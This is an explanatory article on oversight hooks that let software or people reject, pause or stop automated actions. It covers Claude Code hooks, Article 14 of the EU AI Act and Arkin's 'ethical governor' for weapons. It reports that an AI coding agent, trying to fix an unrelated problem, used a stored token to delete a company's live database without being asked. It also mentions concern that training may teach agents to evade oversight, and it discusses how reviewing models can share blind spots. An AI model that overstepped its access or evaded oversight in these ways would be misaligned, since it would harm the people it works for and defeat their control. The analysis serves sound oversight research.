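# Human oversight when software, not a person, calls the reject or the pause

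## What an oversight hook is and who can call it

Human oversight of an automated system consists of the arrangements that let people watch the system in use, understand it, and correct or stop it. To correct or stop it, people need an oversight hook, which is a point built into the system where something outside it can approve, reject, pause or stop an action. The caller is whoever or whatever operates the hook. Engineers designed many hooks for human callers, but the caller is now often another program. For example, a stock exchange's computer halts trading, a glucose sensor suspends an insulin pump, and one AI model rejects a command that another has proposed. A hook can work the same way whether or not a person calls it, so its presence alone does not show whether people oversee the system.

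### A deletion that met no hook

In April 2026 (on the 24th, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page), an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, here edits and commands on a programmer's computer. Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything; it did so while trying to fix an unrelated problem. On the user's machine it found a token, a stored digital key, that opened the whole Railway account, and used it to send a delete command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions.

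Railway already had a hook for this action in its dashboard, the web page meant for people, where a customer who deleted the same data had 48 hours to undo it. The API had no such window and ran the deletion at once for any caller with a valid token. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the backups vanished too and that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to Abdelwahab, the command had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway did recover the data. Railway then added the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

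A hook in the command's path would have given a caller several options. Rejecting means refusing one proposed action while the system keeps running, so the agent would have carried on and perhaps proposed something else. Pausing means suspending the system or one of its tasks until something allows it to continue. Stopping means ending the work with no plan to resume it. Overriding means replacing or setting aside a system's decision. A customer who presses "undo" within the 48 hours overrides the deletion, and an operator who changes a command's parameters before it runs overrides the command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets operators make such changes. The document also describes a design in which agents pause before a consequential action and resume only on an explicit, recorded decision. Railway's delay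 has the opposite default, since the data are deleted unless someone intervenes within 48 hours.

Pausing or stopping a system helps only if it leaves the system in a safe state, meaning that it does no further harm while stopped. A database whose deletion is paused before it runs is in a safe state because the data still exist, but a car whose driving software shuts down in the fast lane is not. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists restoring a safe state and revoking credentials, such as the PocketOS token, among the powers an overseer needs.

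A task can have oversight hooks at different points. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a preview of the plan before work starts, a confirmation before an irreversible step, and an interrupt or takeover while the agent runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system with only an initial consent screen does not meet the standard for oversight, because someone must be able to halt a call mid-workflow.

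### Four arrangements

Hooks in Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can serve quite different callers. Anthropic defines them as commands, web requests, tool calls, model prompts or subordinate agents that run automatically at set moments. Just before using a tool, for example, Claude Code sends the proposed command to the hook, which can return "allow", "deny", "ask" (put the question to the user) or "defer" (keep the call for a later answer). If several hooks return different answers, the most restrictive one applies.

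In the simplest arrangement, a person decides whether a command runs. Claude Code, for example, displays a command that would delete a database and waits for the user to approve or reject it.

Software can also pick out certain cases and alert a person, who then decides. A script might return "ask" for every command that touches a live database and leave the rest alone. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a version for teams of agents in which an uncertain agent sends a request to an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the team, and the orchestrator determines whether a human sees it. This arrangement fails when a case that should reach a person does not. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on, particularly if its designers gave it no explicit mechanism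 for handing over to a person.

A third possibility is software that applies a fixed rule that a person wrote. In a worked example from Anthropic, a script searches each command for `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. If it finds that text, it returns "deny", and Claude Code blocks the command and passes the reason to the model. Otherwise it returns no decision, and the command goes on to the normal permission check. The script catches only the text it searches for, so it would not have blocked the PocketOS deletion, which was sent as a web request with no `rm` in it. A fixed rule can also approve requests, because Claude Code lets a hook answer a permission request on the user's behalf. Anthropic advises users to keep such rules narrow, because one with an empty filter approves every request.

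Software can judge a proposed action in a person's place. Claude Code can send the action, with written instructions, to a Claude model that answers yes or no. In an experimental variant, the reviewing model can read files and search the code for up to 50 turns before it answers.

Fixed rules and software judges both remove the person from the moment of decision, but they need different checks. With a fixed rule, a person decided in advance and anyone who can read the script can predict what it will do, so the question is whether its author foresaw the case. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that no author can foresee every case, because a new fact can cancel a reason that previously held. In their example, an agent that handles a researcher's mail may decline unsolicited media requests, but that permission lapses when the journalist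 turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. They therefore want rules to include escalation triggers, which are conditions such as novelty or high stakes under which the agent must hand the case back to a person.

A software judge can handle a case that nobody foresaw, but nobody can look up its answer beforehand, so people have to measure how often it errs. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Human reviewers have both rates too. A further worry with a software judge is that it shares the blind spots of the system it reviews, which is plausible where one Claude model checks another.

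### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for the human's position have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used "human in the loop" for weapons that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and "human on the loop" for weapons that can do both under an operator who can override them. Human Rights Watch still counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. The weapons debate also produced the demand for meaningful human control, which requires people to keep the kind of control that makes them responsible for what a system does. Outside weapons, a human is in the loop when an action waits for a person's decision, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

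Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace this spatial picture with a causal one. Human involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without it. It is corrective if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result. They liken constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch. A permission prompt is a gate, and Railway's 48-hour window is a switch. If the person does nothing, the process stops at the prompt, whereas Railway's deletion goes through.

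A person can use the switch live, or review the logs later and adjust the system for next time. A person can also set limits beforehand, which Baum and Laux call the anticipatory mode. In their example of emergency braking, the car brakes too fast for anyone to step in, but someone who can adjust the trigger distance still influences when it brakes. They require that the person be able to inspect the system's behaviour and revise the limits. A setting that nobody can revisit during the system's life is part of its design, not a form of human involvement.

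These definitions cover only human roles. Extending them to software callers goes beyond the paper, but it is useful. When a model must approve every command, it is a gate, but no person is in the loop. A person is on the loop if they can see the model's answers and either reverse them or change its instructions. A fixed rule qualifies under the anticipatory mode as long as someone keeps checking and revising it, but its claim is much weaker if its author wrote it once and forgot it.

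Baum and Laux require an overseer to have the preparation and the position to monitor and intervene. In their terms, someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene, possibly with technological support such as automated warnings. A program that does all the monitoring and intervening by itself falls outside that definition, however well it performs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that natural persons can oversee high-risk systems.

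### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system tells them without checking it. A recommendation narrows the options a person considers, and people readily assume that software working on complex data is more likely to be right than they are. The European Data Protection Supervisor adds that operators may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. The Supervisor concludes that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. On that reasoning, an operator who clicks reflexively after an alert is close to letting the software decide the case. The bias may also lead people who rely on alerts to take the lack of one as proof that all is well.

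Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission requests, nearly all harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, link it to the double role of an agent's user, who wants the task finished and must also vet the steps. If the agent asks less often, however, a request may arrive after an irreversible step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved research problem. The wording of a prompt also matters, because a bare "allow this action?" does not show people what authority they are granting. Fatigue is a practical argument for letting software call the hook, since a fixed rule applies the same check to every request.

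### Five questions for comparing cases

A system can have a hook and a person beside it and still lack oversight, so anyone comparing systems has to look at what surrounds the hook. Five questions cover most of it.

- Who set the rule? It may not be the person at the keyboard. Claude Code lets an organisation's administrators install hooks that users cannot switch off from their own settings. In the PocketOS case, Railway chose both the 48-hour window and the routes on which it applied.
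- Who is told when it fires? A Claude Code hook that runs successfully normally shows the user nothing, though one that approves a request on the user's behalf leaves a line in the transcript. People cannot correct a wrong refusal, or a wrong approval, that they never hear about.
- Who can reverse it in time? *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may fail with agents that act at superhuman speed or take irreversible steps. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. A wrongful pause needs reversing as well, and the person it harms may have no access to the control that lifts it.
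- What happens when it fails to fire? If a Claude Code hook crashes or its web service does not respond, the action usually proceeds, unless someone has configured the hook to block on failure. A hook can also be in perfect order and off the path, as Railway's was.
- Who answers for the result? Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Baum and colleagues place the duty to answer on the person who set the agent's terms, even without fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. That is harder to apply when several parties set the terms. PocketOS's founder blamed "systemic failures" at the AI and cloud providers, as Tom's Hardware reported, while Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which type of token to choose.

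## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: must the overseer be a person?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, assigns human oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies, so a program cannot be the overseer. A program can still make the call, because nothing in the article stops a provider from building in a pause that software operates. Most of the text covers what people must be able to do, not what they must do each time. It remains an open question how directly a person must be involved in each case. Someone may need the power to step in when the software gets a case wrong, or it may be enough that someone set the software's rule, watches how it works and can withdraw it.

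### Which systems the article covers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, for which EU product law requires an outside assessment, or because its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or helping officials to examine asylum claims. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it.

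The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, and lawmakers postponed the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

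Much of the software that operates oversight hooks falls outside the article. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, so a script that searches commands for a fixed piece of text is probably not an AI system by itself. Many AI agents fall outside the article too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do, so an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while a coding agent is mainly subject to transparency duties and, in some cases, product cybersecurity law. Under this classification, Article 14 would not have applied to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. For systems like it, the article is a useful standard for comparison but is not legally binding.

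Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its documentation presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A provider therefore cannot keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk class simply by staying vague about its uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is also not enough if the marketing promotes that use.

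Adding a person does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the European Commission's draft, the only test for an Annex III system is whether its intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement does not change that purpose. The person's role can matter indirectly, because it may help a provider prove that a system is exempt on the grounds that it does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, or only improves something a person has already finished. Even a person with the power to overturn the output does not change the classification, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the draft more loosely, as a rule that a person who cannot overturn the output does not take a system out of the class, which could wrongly suggest that a person who can overturn it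 does.

Under the draft, the Commission would also classify several AI systems as one system where together they materially influence a decision about an individual, and it extends this rule to agents that work through linked actions. Suppose an employer lets one model rank job applicants and a second model veto rankings that look discriminatory. The veto affects who gets an interview, so the two models would probably form a single high-risk system, and people would have to oversee the second model too. This is an inference from the general rule, since the Commission does not discuss software vetoes. If it is correct, a provider could not present a reviewing model as an overseer outside the system.

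According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and closed its consultation on 23 July. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has also promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and advice on Article 14 itself would belong there.

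### What each clause leaves to software

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Automatic checks alone cannot satisfy this. Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present, and the wording supports this because the duty concerns design. An engineer who wrote a rule before launch and then forgot it does not count as the overseer, because the oversight must cover the period when the system is in use.

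Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include risk management (Article 9) and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), and an automatic cut-off could well help a provider meet one of them. Human oversight would then exist partly to address the risks that the cut-off misses, so it would be odd to count the cut-off as the oversight too.

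Paragraph 3 leaves the most room for software. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, when technically feasible, or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A pause called by a program fits easily among the built-in measures. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, also supports this reading by mentioning constraints that the system cannot override. A fixed rule can be such a constraint if it runs outside the model whose actions it limits. Nannini and colleagues similarly want providers to restrict an agent's access rights outside the generative model. A second model with a veto fits the recital's description less well, because the first model's text may influence the second model's answer.

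To implement the first three paragraphs, paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the natural persons assigned to oversight do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, including spotting anomalies. Software can spot anomalies, and in a busy system it probably must. A person still has to understand the system's limitations and, if a program decides when to pause the system, these include the program's miss rate and false alarm rate.

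Under point (b), people must be able to remain aware of their own automation bias. This requirement makes sense only for a human overseer. A software reviewer can make systematic errors, but a provider cannot enable it to be aware of a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they find nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose only this one.

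Point (c) requires that people can interpret the output correctly, using the available interpretation tools. A reviewing model that explains a rejection could be one such tool, though the person then has to judge the explanation as well.

Point (d) is the most demanding for software callers. It requires that people be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A program that rejects an agent's proposed action is disregarding an output, but the article gives that power to a person. "Particular" refers to single cases, so someone who can change a rule for next month but can do nothing about today's refusal does not obviously have this ability. If the reviewing program belongs to the same high-risk system as the agent, its refusals are outputs too, and a person needs to be able to reverse them.

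Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Once someone presses the button, software may have to finish or undo half-completed steps so that the stopped system does no harm. Software may also trigger the stop itself, but a provider would fall short of point (e) if only software could do so.

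Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires people to check every case. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second algorithm cannot replace either of them. The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, but the rest of the article still applies.

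Lawmakers expressly required a human decision before each action in paragraph 5, but only for one kind of system. That makes it hard to read a general duty of case-by-case approval into paragraphs 1 to 4.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons who have the competence, training and authority for it, so a company that named a program as an overseer would be in breach. The company must also use the system according to the provider's instructions. As Baum and colleagues explain, the provider has to make effective oversight possible and the deployer has to organise it. A deployer that attaches its own reviewing software may take on the provider's duties too, because Article 25 imposes them on a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether even writing an agent's operating rules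 could have that effect.

### A strict and a permissive reading

On a strict reading of these clauses, software that calls the reject or the pause is a safety measure. It may work very well, and the Act may even require something like it, but there is human oversight only if a person can also intervene. On a permissive reading, a person who sets the software's rule, watches its results and can revoke it is overseeing the system, and the software is carrying out that person's decision.

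The two readings can give different results for the CV-screening agent. Suppose a program pauses the agent whenever its rejection rate for women rises above a threshold. A personnel officer chose the threshold, reads a weekly report and can change or remove the rule. If the officer can also stop the agent at any time and put a rejected applicant back on the list, the arrangement satisfies both readings. If the officer has only the weekly report and control over the rule, the arrangement can satisfy only the permissive reading.

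The wording better supports the strict reading. Points (d) and (e) describe powers over particular situations and over a running system, and Article 26 assigns those powers to named people. Bauer's interpretation also supports this reading, since a requirement that a human be able to override concerns that human's powers, whatever else the system contains. This support is indirect, because Bauer does not address software callers. The strict reading requires little presence from the officer, who may be away when the program pauses the agent.

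A stop button is little help when a system acts faster than anyone can react. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament acknowledged that a human in the loop is not feasible as a corrective in every case. If the strict reading applied without exception, providers of such fast systems would have to either keep them off the market or install a button that nobody could press in time.

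Baum and colleagues come nearest to defending the permissive reading. They argue that oversight of AI agents must shift largely to before and after the agent acts. An agent that handles dozens of messages an hour is of little use if someone must approve each one, and a person who reviews only the overall pattern finds out about harm too late. They therefore divide each task into a cycle in which a person specifies the agent's rules, values and limits, the agent acts, and the person then inspects the record and revises the limits for the next round. The whole cycle takes place while the system is in service, which answers the objection that setting rules is design rather than oversight "in use".

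They also match their conditions to paragraph 4. A record that people can inspect serves point (a), and limits written as intelligible reasons, rather than as a bare list of prohibitions, serve point (c). For points (d) and (e), they rely on the person's ability to modify the limits and on safeguards outside the agent that implement its escalation triggers. They match nothing to point (b), on automation bias. Their scheme allows software to block actions by itself, and one design they cite includes a guard that enforces the limits while the agent runs.

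Baum and colleagues argue that setting rules complements live intervention, but they do not claim it can replace it. They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which a company keeps tidy rules and inspection records that have no effect on how the system behaves. They think the evidence on deployed agents suggests that current systems do not meet their conditions, and if so, they want high-risk deployments to wait. They leave open whether going ahead anyway would breach Article 14, because under paragraph 3 the answer depends on each system's risks, autonomy and context.

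Both readings allow software to call the reject or the pause, and both require people who understand the system and can change or stop it, so the disagreement is fairly narrow. It concerns systems in which people can revise the rule but cannot intervene in the current case. If such intervention is technically possible, the words "in any particular situation" weigh heavily against a provider who leaves it out, and it is hard to see proportionality as an excuse. If it is not possible, the permissive reading is at its strongest because of the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", though the provider would still have to show that oversight through rules is effective for the risks involved. Courts have had no occasion to choose between the readings because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

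In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt find the Act's oversight duties ill-suited to AI agents, which are meant to run largely without people. Nannini and colleagues note that the Act does not define "agent", and that as of early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents. They expect any standard for Article 14 to address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. They also worry that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, may teach an agent to evade oversight. A stop that depends on the agent's cooperation would be of little use against that. Nannini and colleagues conclude, more firmly than Baum and colleagues, that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

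### The Spanish guide and the draft European standard

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, is stricter than the wording of Article 14. Its guide for companies (AESIA, 2025) distinguishes three levels of human involvement. "Human in command" must always be present, and means that people keep ultimate responsibility and make the critical decisions. "Human in the loop" has its usual meaning, but AESIA uses "human on the loop" more narrowly than most writers do, for oversight after a fully automated action, when a person can still reverse it.

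For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. In its insulin pump example, a doctor would have to approve the doses. AESIA does not particularly recommend reviewing actions afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. Under this advice, software could screen actions but could not give final approval. However, AESIA also acknowledges that people often cannot intervene in every action at high volumes, and it does not explain what a company should do when a high-risk system has too many actions for its staff to validate. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the Omnibus.

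Whatever level a company chooses, AESIA wants a mechanism that can deactivate the system immediately and a record of both what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. It also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment, such as a grant that does not match a family's income, so that the deployer can see whether staff catch them. The same test would provide an estimate of a software reviewer's miss rate. A deployer could then test the person who watches the reviewer by planting errors in the reviewer's answers.

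The European standards bodies are preparing a standard on human oversight. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, according to the European Parliament. The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, released the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August, with a public enquiry that ran until 7 October.

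DIN's public contents page lists the clause titles but not the requirements under them, so it shows only which problems the drafters took up. One clause deals with the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect that people will be unable to intervene in real time in some high-risk systems. The title doesn't show what a provider must do in that case, and the answer could decide much of the dispute between the two readings. Neighbouring clauses cover the time available for a reaction, overload and conflict, and limits on the risk that may remain when the deployer implements the measures.

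The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no separate heading there for approval of every action, the approach AESIA favours. Alert-triggered intervention resembles an arrangement where software picks out a case and a person decides it, although the heading alone does not rule out an automatic response. But a later part of the contents page lists functions for a "designated person" to disregard, override or reverse an output and to bring the system into a safe state, which closely follows points (d) and (e).

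One clause covers the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" in remote biometric identification. This appears to describe software that blocks a match until people have reviewed it. If so, the program would be calling the hook to make sure that people decide, which is nearly the opposite of deciding for them.

### "A human or another external agent"

Engineers who write international standards have approached control without assuming that a person exercises it. BSI's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, posted by Britain's national standards body, is an early proposal for ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. It describes an intervention as a transfer of control between an AI system and "a human or another external agent", which would include a supervising program.

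The proposal treats this transfer as an engineering problem. Designers should identify in advance the points at which control may pass, and make the transfer easy within reasonable limits of time and energy, with as little interruption as possible to either side. They also have to allow for uncertainty on both sides during the transfer, and then test whether it works. The proposal refers to ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terms and concepts, for a scale of automated systems that runs from direct external control to none. The published version, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), kept the same broad scope of observing and changing a system's state, transferring control and verifying the result. The published scope does not repeat the proposal's phrase about another external agent.

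This does not conflict with Article 14, because controllability and oversight are different properties. A system is controllable if something outside it can reliably change what it does. Article 14 also requires that natural persons hold that power and have the understanding to use it. A provider might follow the ISO/IEC approach, connect every control to another program and produce a highly controllable system that no person oversees. A deployer can also appoint a capable, well-trained overseer who can do little except watch because the system has no working stop.

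### If people oversee badly

The strongest practical case for letting software call the reject or the pause comes from critics of human oversight. Baum and colleagues cite several works, including Ben Green's 2022 article on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, for the point that effective oversight is hard to achieve, even when a system presents a clear moment for a decision. Bauer reports a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer adds that people lose the ability to override a system precisely when it is good, presumably because they get so little practice at disagreeing with it. An inspector can check that a company appointed and trained someone, but cannot readily see whether that person would catch a mistake.

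Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act handles this problem awkwardly. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, whose staff do the overseeing. Awareness also does not address the design and working context, which both contribute to the bias. Enforcement would be difficult too, because proving that bias distorted a decision usually requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which is unknown in many cases. They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that both providers and deployers are held to it. The contents page of prEN 18229-3 lists a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes further than awareness.

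Leiden University's *Human in the loop* reports that civil servants can be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the understanding or the time to influence them. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act, describes this as setting the human up for failure. An organisation may also treat the person's presence as a reason to relax its other safeguards, and Fink warns that a human should not be the only safeguard against a disastrous decision.

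None of these writers proposes replacing the overseer with software, but their criticisms affect the case for doing so. If people are poor at repetitive checking, it makes sense to let a program do the checking and call the hook. Fink's account suggests a similar division of labour, since people are not good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output but can give an affected person a hearing. A program might therefore pause a doubtful benefits decision, and an official might listen to the applicant before deciding whether to lift the pause.

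The program does not eliminate automation bias, since an official may instead come to trust any decision it doesn't reject or pause, and has even fewer occasions to practise disagreeing. The problem of blame may get worse, because a company can still name one employee as the overseer of thousands of automated refusals and approvals a day, and that employee will be less likely than before to know about the one that went wrong. Fink's chapter assesses oversight by the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. The program can weaken all three unless the deployer gives the person the power to reverse its decisions, an account of its errors and enough time to examine them.

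The software may also be bad at the job. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent that acted as chief executive. Results in Anthropic's own offices improved substantially, but it is unclear how much the second agent contributed, since the models had also changed. At the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

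## A software veto on weapons and the idea of meaningful human control

The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so Article 14 does not apply to weapons. But the debate about human control over weapons is older than the Act and has covered software vetoes in more detail. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues presented a prototype "ethical governor", a program that checks each lethal action a robot plans against coded rules of war and suppresses the action if it breaks one. In 2013 campaigners began to demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. A governor that worked perfectly could prevent every unlawful attack without anyone's involvement, but people might still lack the kind of control the campaigners wanted.

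### How the governor checks an attack

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the machinery that carries it out, so a command to fire has to pass through it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe these steps:

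1. The governor turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It does this afresh for every proposed action.
2. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If not, the robot may not fire, but it can manoeuvre for a better look.
3. It tests the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may use force. A single violation is enough to suppress the attack.
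4. It tests the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. At least one must apply, such as an order to attack enemy convoys.
5. It searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If every combination would do too much harm for the target's military importance, it suppresses the attack.
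6. If all the checks succeed, a final component called the "lethality permitter" lets the command through to the weapons. Otherwise the robot continues its mission without firing, and the governor reports the broken rule to the planning software and the operator.

The governor's veto is therefore a reject, not a pause. It allows an attack only when an obligation requires it, which makes it stricter than the laws of war, since they permit many attacks that no order requires. Arkin's team included this requirement partly to make responsibility clearer, because the operator reads and accepts the list of obligations before the mission.

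In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The researchers based the scene loosely on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The drone's control software proposed an attack, as it did for every identified enemy, and the governor suppressed it because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. The rule checked only the location, so a funeral in an open field would not have triggered it.

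The governor also does not forbid all civilian deaths. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor ruled out release positions that would damage either building and chose one that could kill the people in the taxi. The harm it allows depends on a rating of the target's military importance from 1 to 5. The prototype allowed no collateral damage for a target rated 1, but even a high level for a target rated 5. People set these values beforehand, and the researchers chose them only for illustration.

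The design also assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians, which Arkin and colleagues acknowledge was beyond the state of the art in most situations. A rule that protects civilians does nothing for a civilian the robot mistakes for a soldier. Similar errors have happened in war. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries misidentified and shot down friendly aircraft. In an earlier report on the project, which Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called its first steps "very preliminary".

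A companion program, the ethical adaptor, acts after the robot has fired. It keeps a running score that the researchers call "guilt", though they do not think the robot feels any. The score rises if people criticise the robot's conduct or if an attack does significantly more damage than the robot had estimated. The amount added is *a*(β − θ), where β measures the harm, θ is a threshold set for the robot and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1. As the score rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. When the score reaches its maximum, the adaptor withdraws permission to fire until people have reviewed the mission, but the robot may continue with tasks such as reconnaissance.

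Software calls this pause because of the system's own record, which few of the hooks described so far can do. The weak point is the factor *a*, which shrinks as the mission becomes more important, so the same civilian deaths move the robot less toward a pause on an important mission than on a minor one.

### Overriding a refusal or a permission

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) let people overrule the governor to release a shot or to stop one, but made releasing a shot much harder.

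Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must enter authorisation codes to override the governor's refusal to fire. The screen first lists each rule the shot would break, with an explanation, and the operator must tick them off one by one. The system then reports the override to higher authorities. A single operator can immediately stop a shot that the governor has permitted, using the console and without having to read an explanation first.

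| Governor | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | None | The robot cannot fire |
| Refuses | Yes, by two people | The robot can fire |
| Permits | None | The robot can fire |
| Permits | Yes, by one person | The robot cannot fire |

The final permission is the "exclusive or" of the two settings, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Taken literally, this rule is dangerous, because an operator might override a permitted shot just as the governor withdraws its permission, and the override would then turn a refusal into a permission. The two-person requirement ought to prevent that, but a stop command that always sets the permission to "no" is safer. Arkin and colleagues also describe this version.

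Arkin and colleagues base their case for letting people override the governor's refusal to fire on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that leaders may set aside the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". They insist that only people may make that choice. They generally advise against overriding, and suggest that designers might do better to leave the option out so that the system can err only by not firing. If people override the governor, the researchers consider the robot an extension of the soldier rather than autonomous, and those who overrode it accept all responsibility for the shot.

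An operator who can stop a permitted shot is "on the loop". The operator has little chance to intervene if the robot fires within a second of receiving permission, and the override design sets no minimum delay.

### Meaningful human control

The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group is named after an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore be morally responsible for them. Many diplomats and scholars adopted the phrase, which drew attention to the quality of the control and avoided the ambiguous image of a human "in the loop". Denmark, for example, wanted all use of force to remain under meaningful human control.

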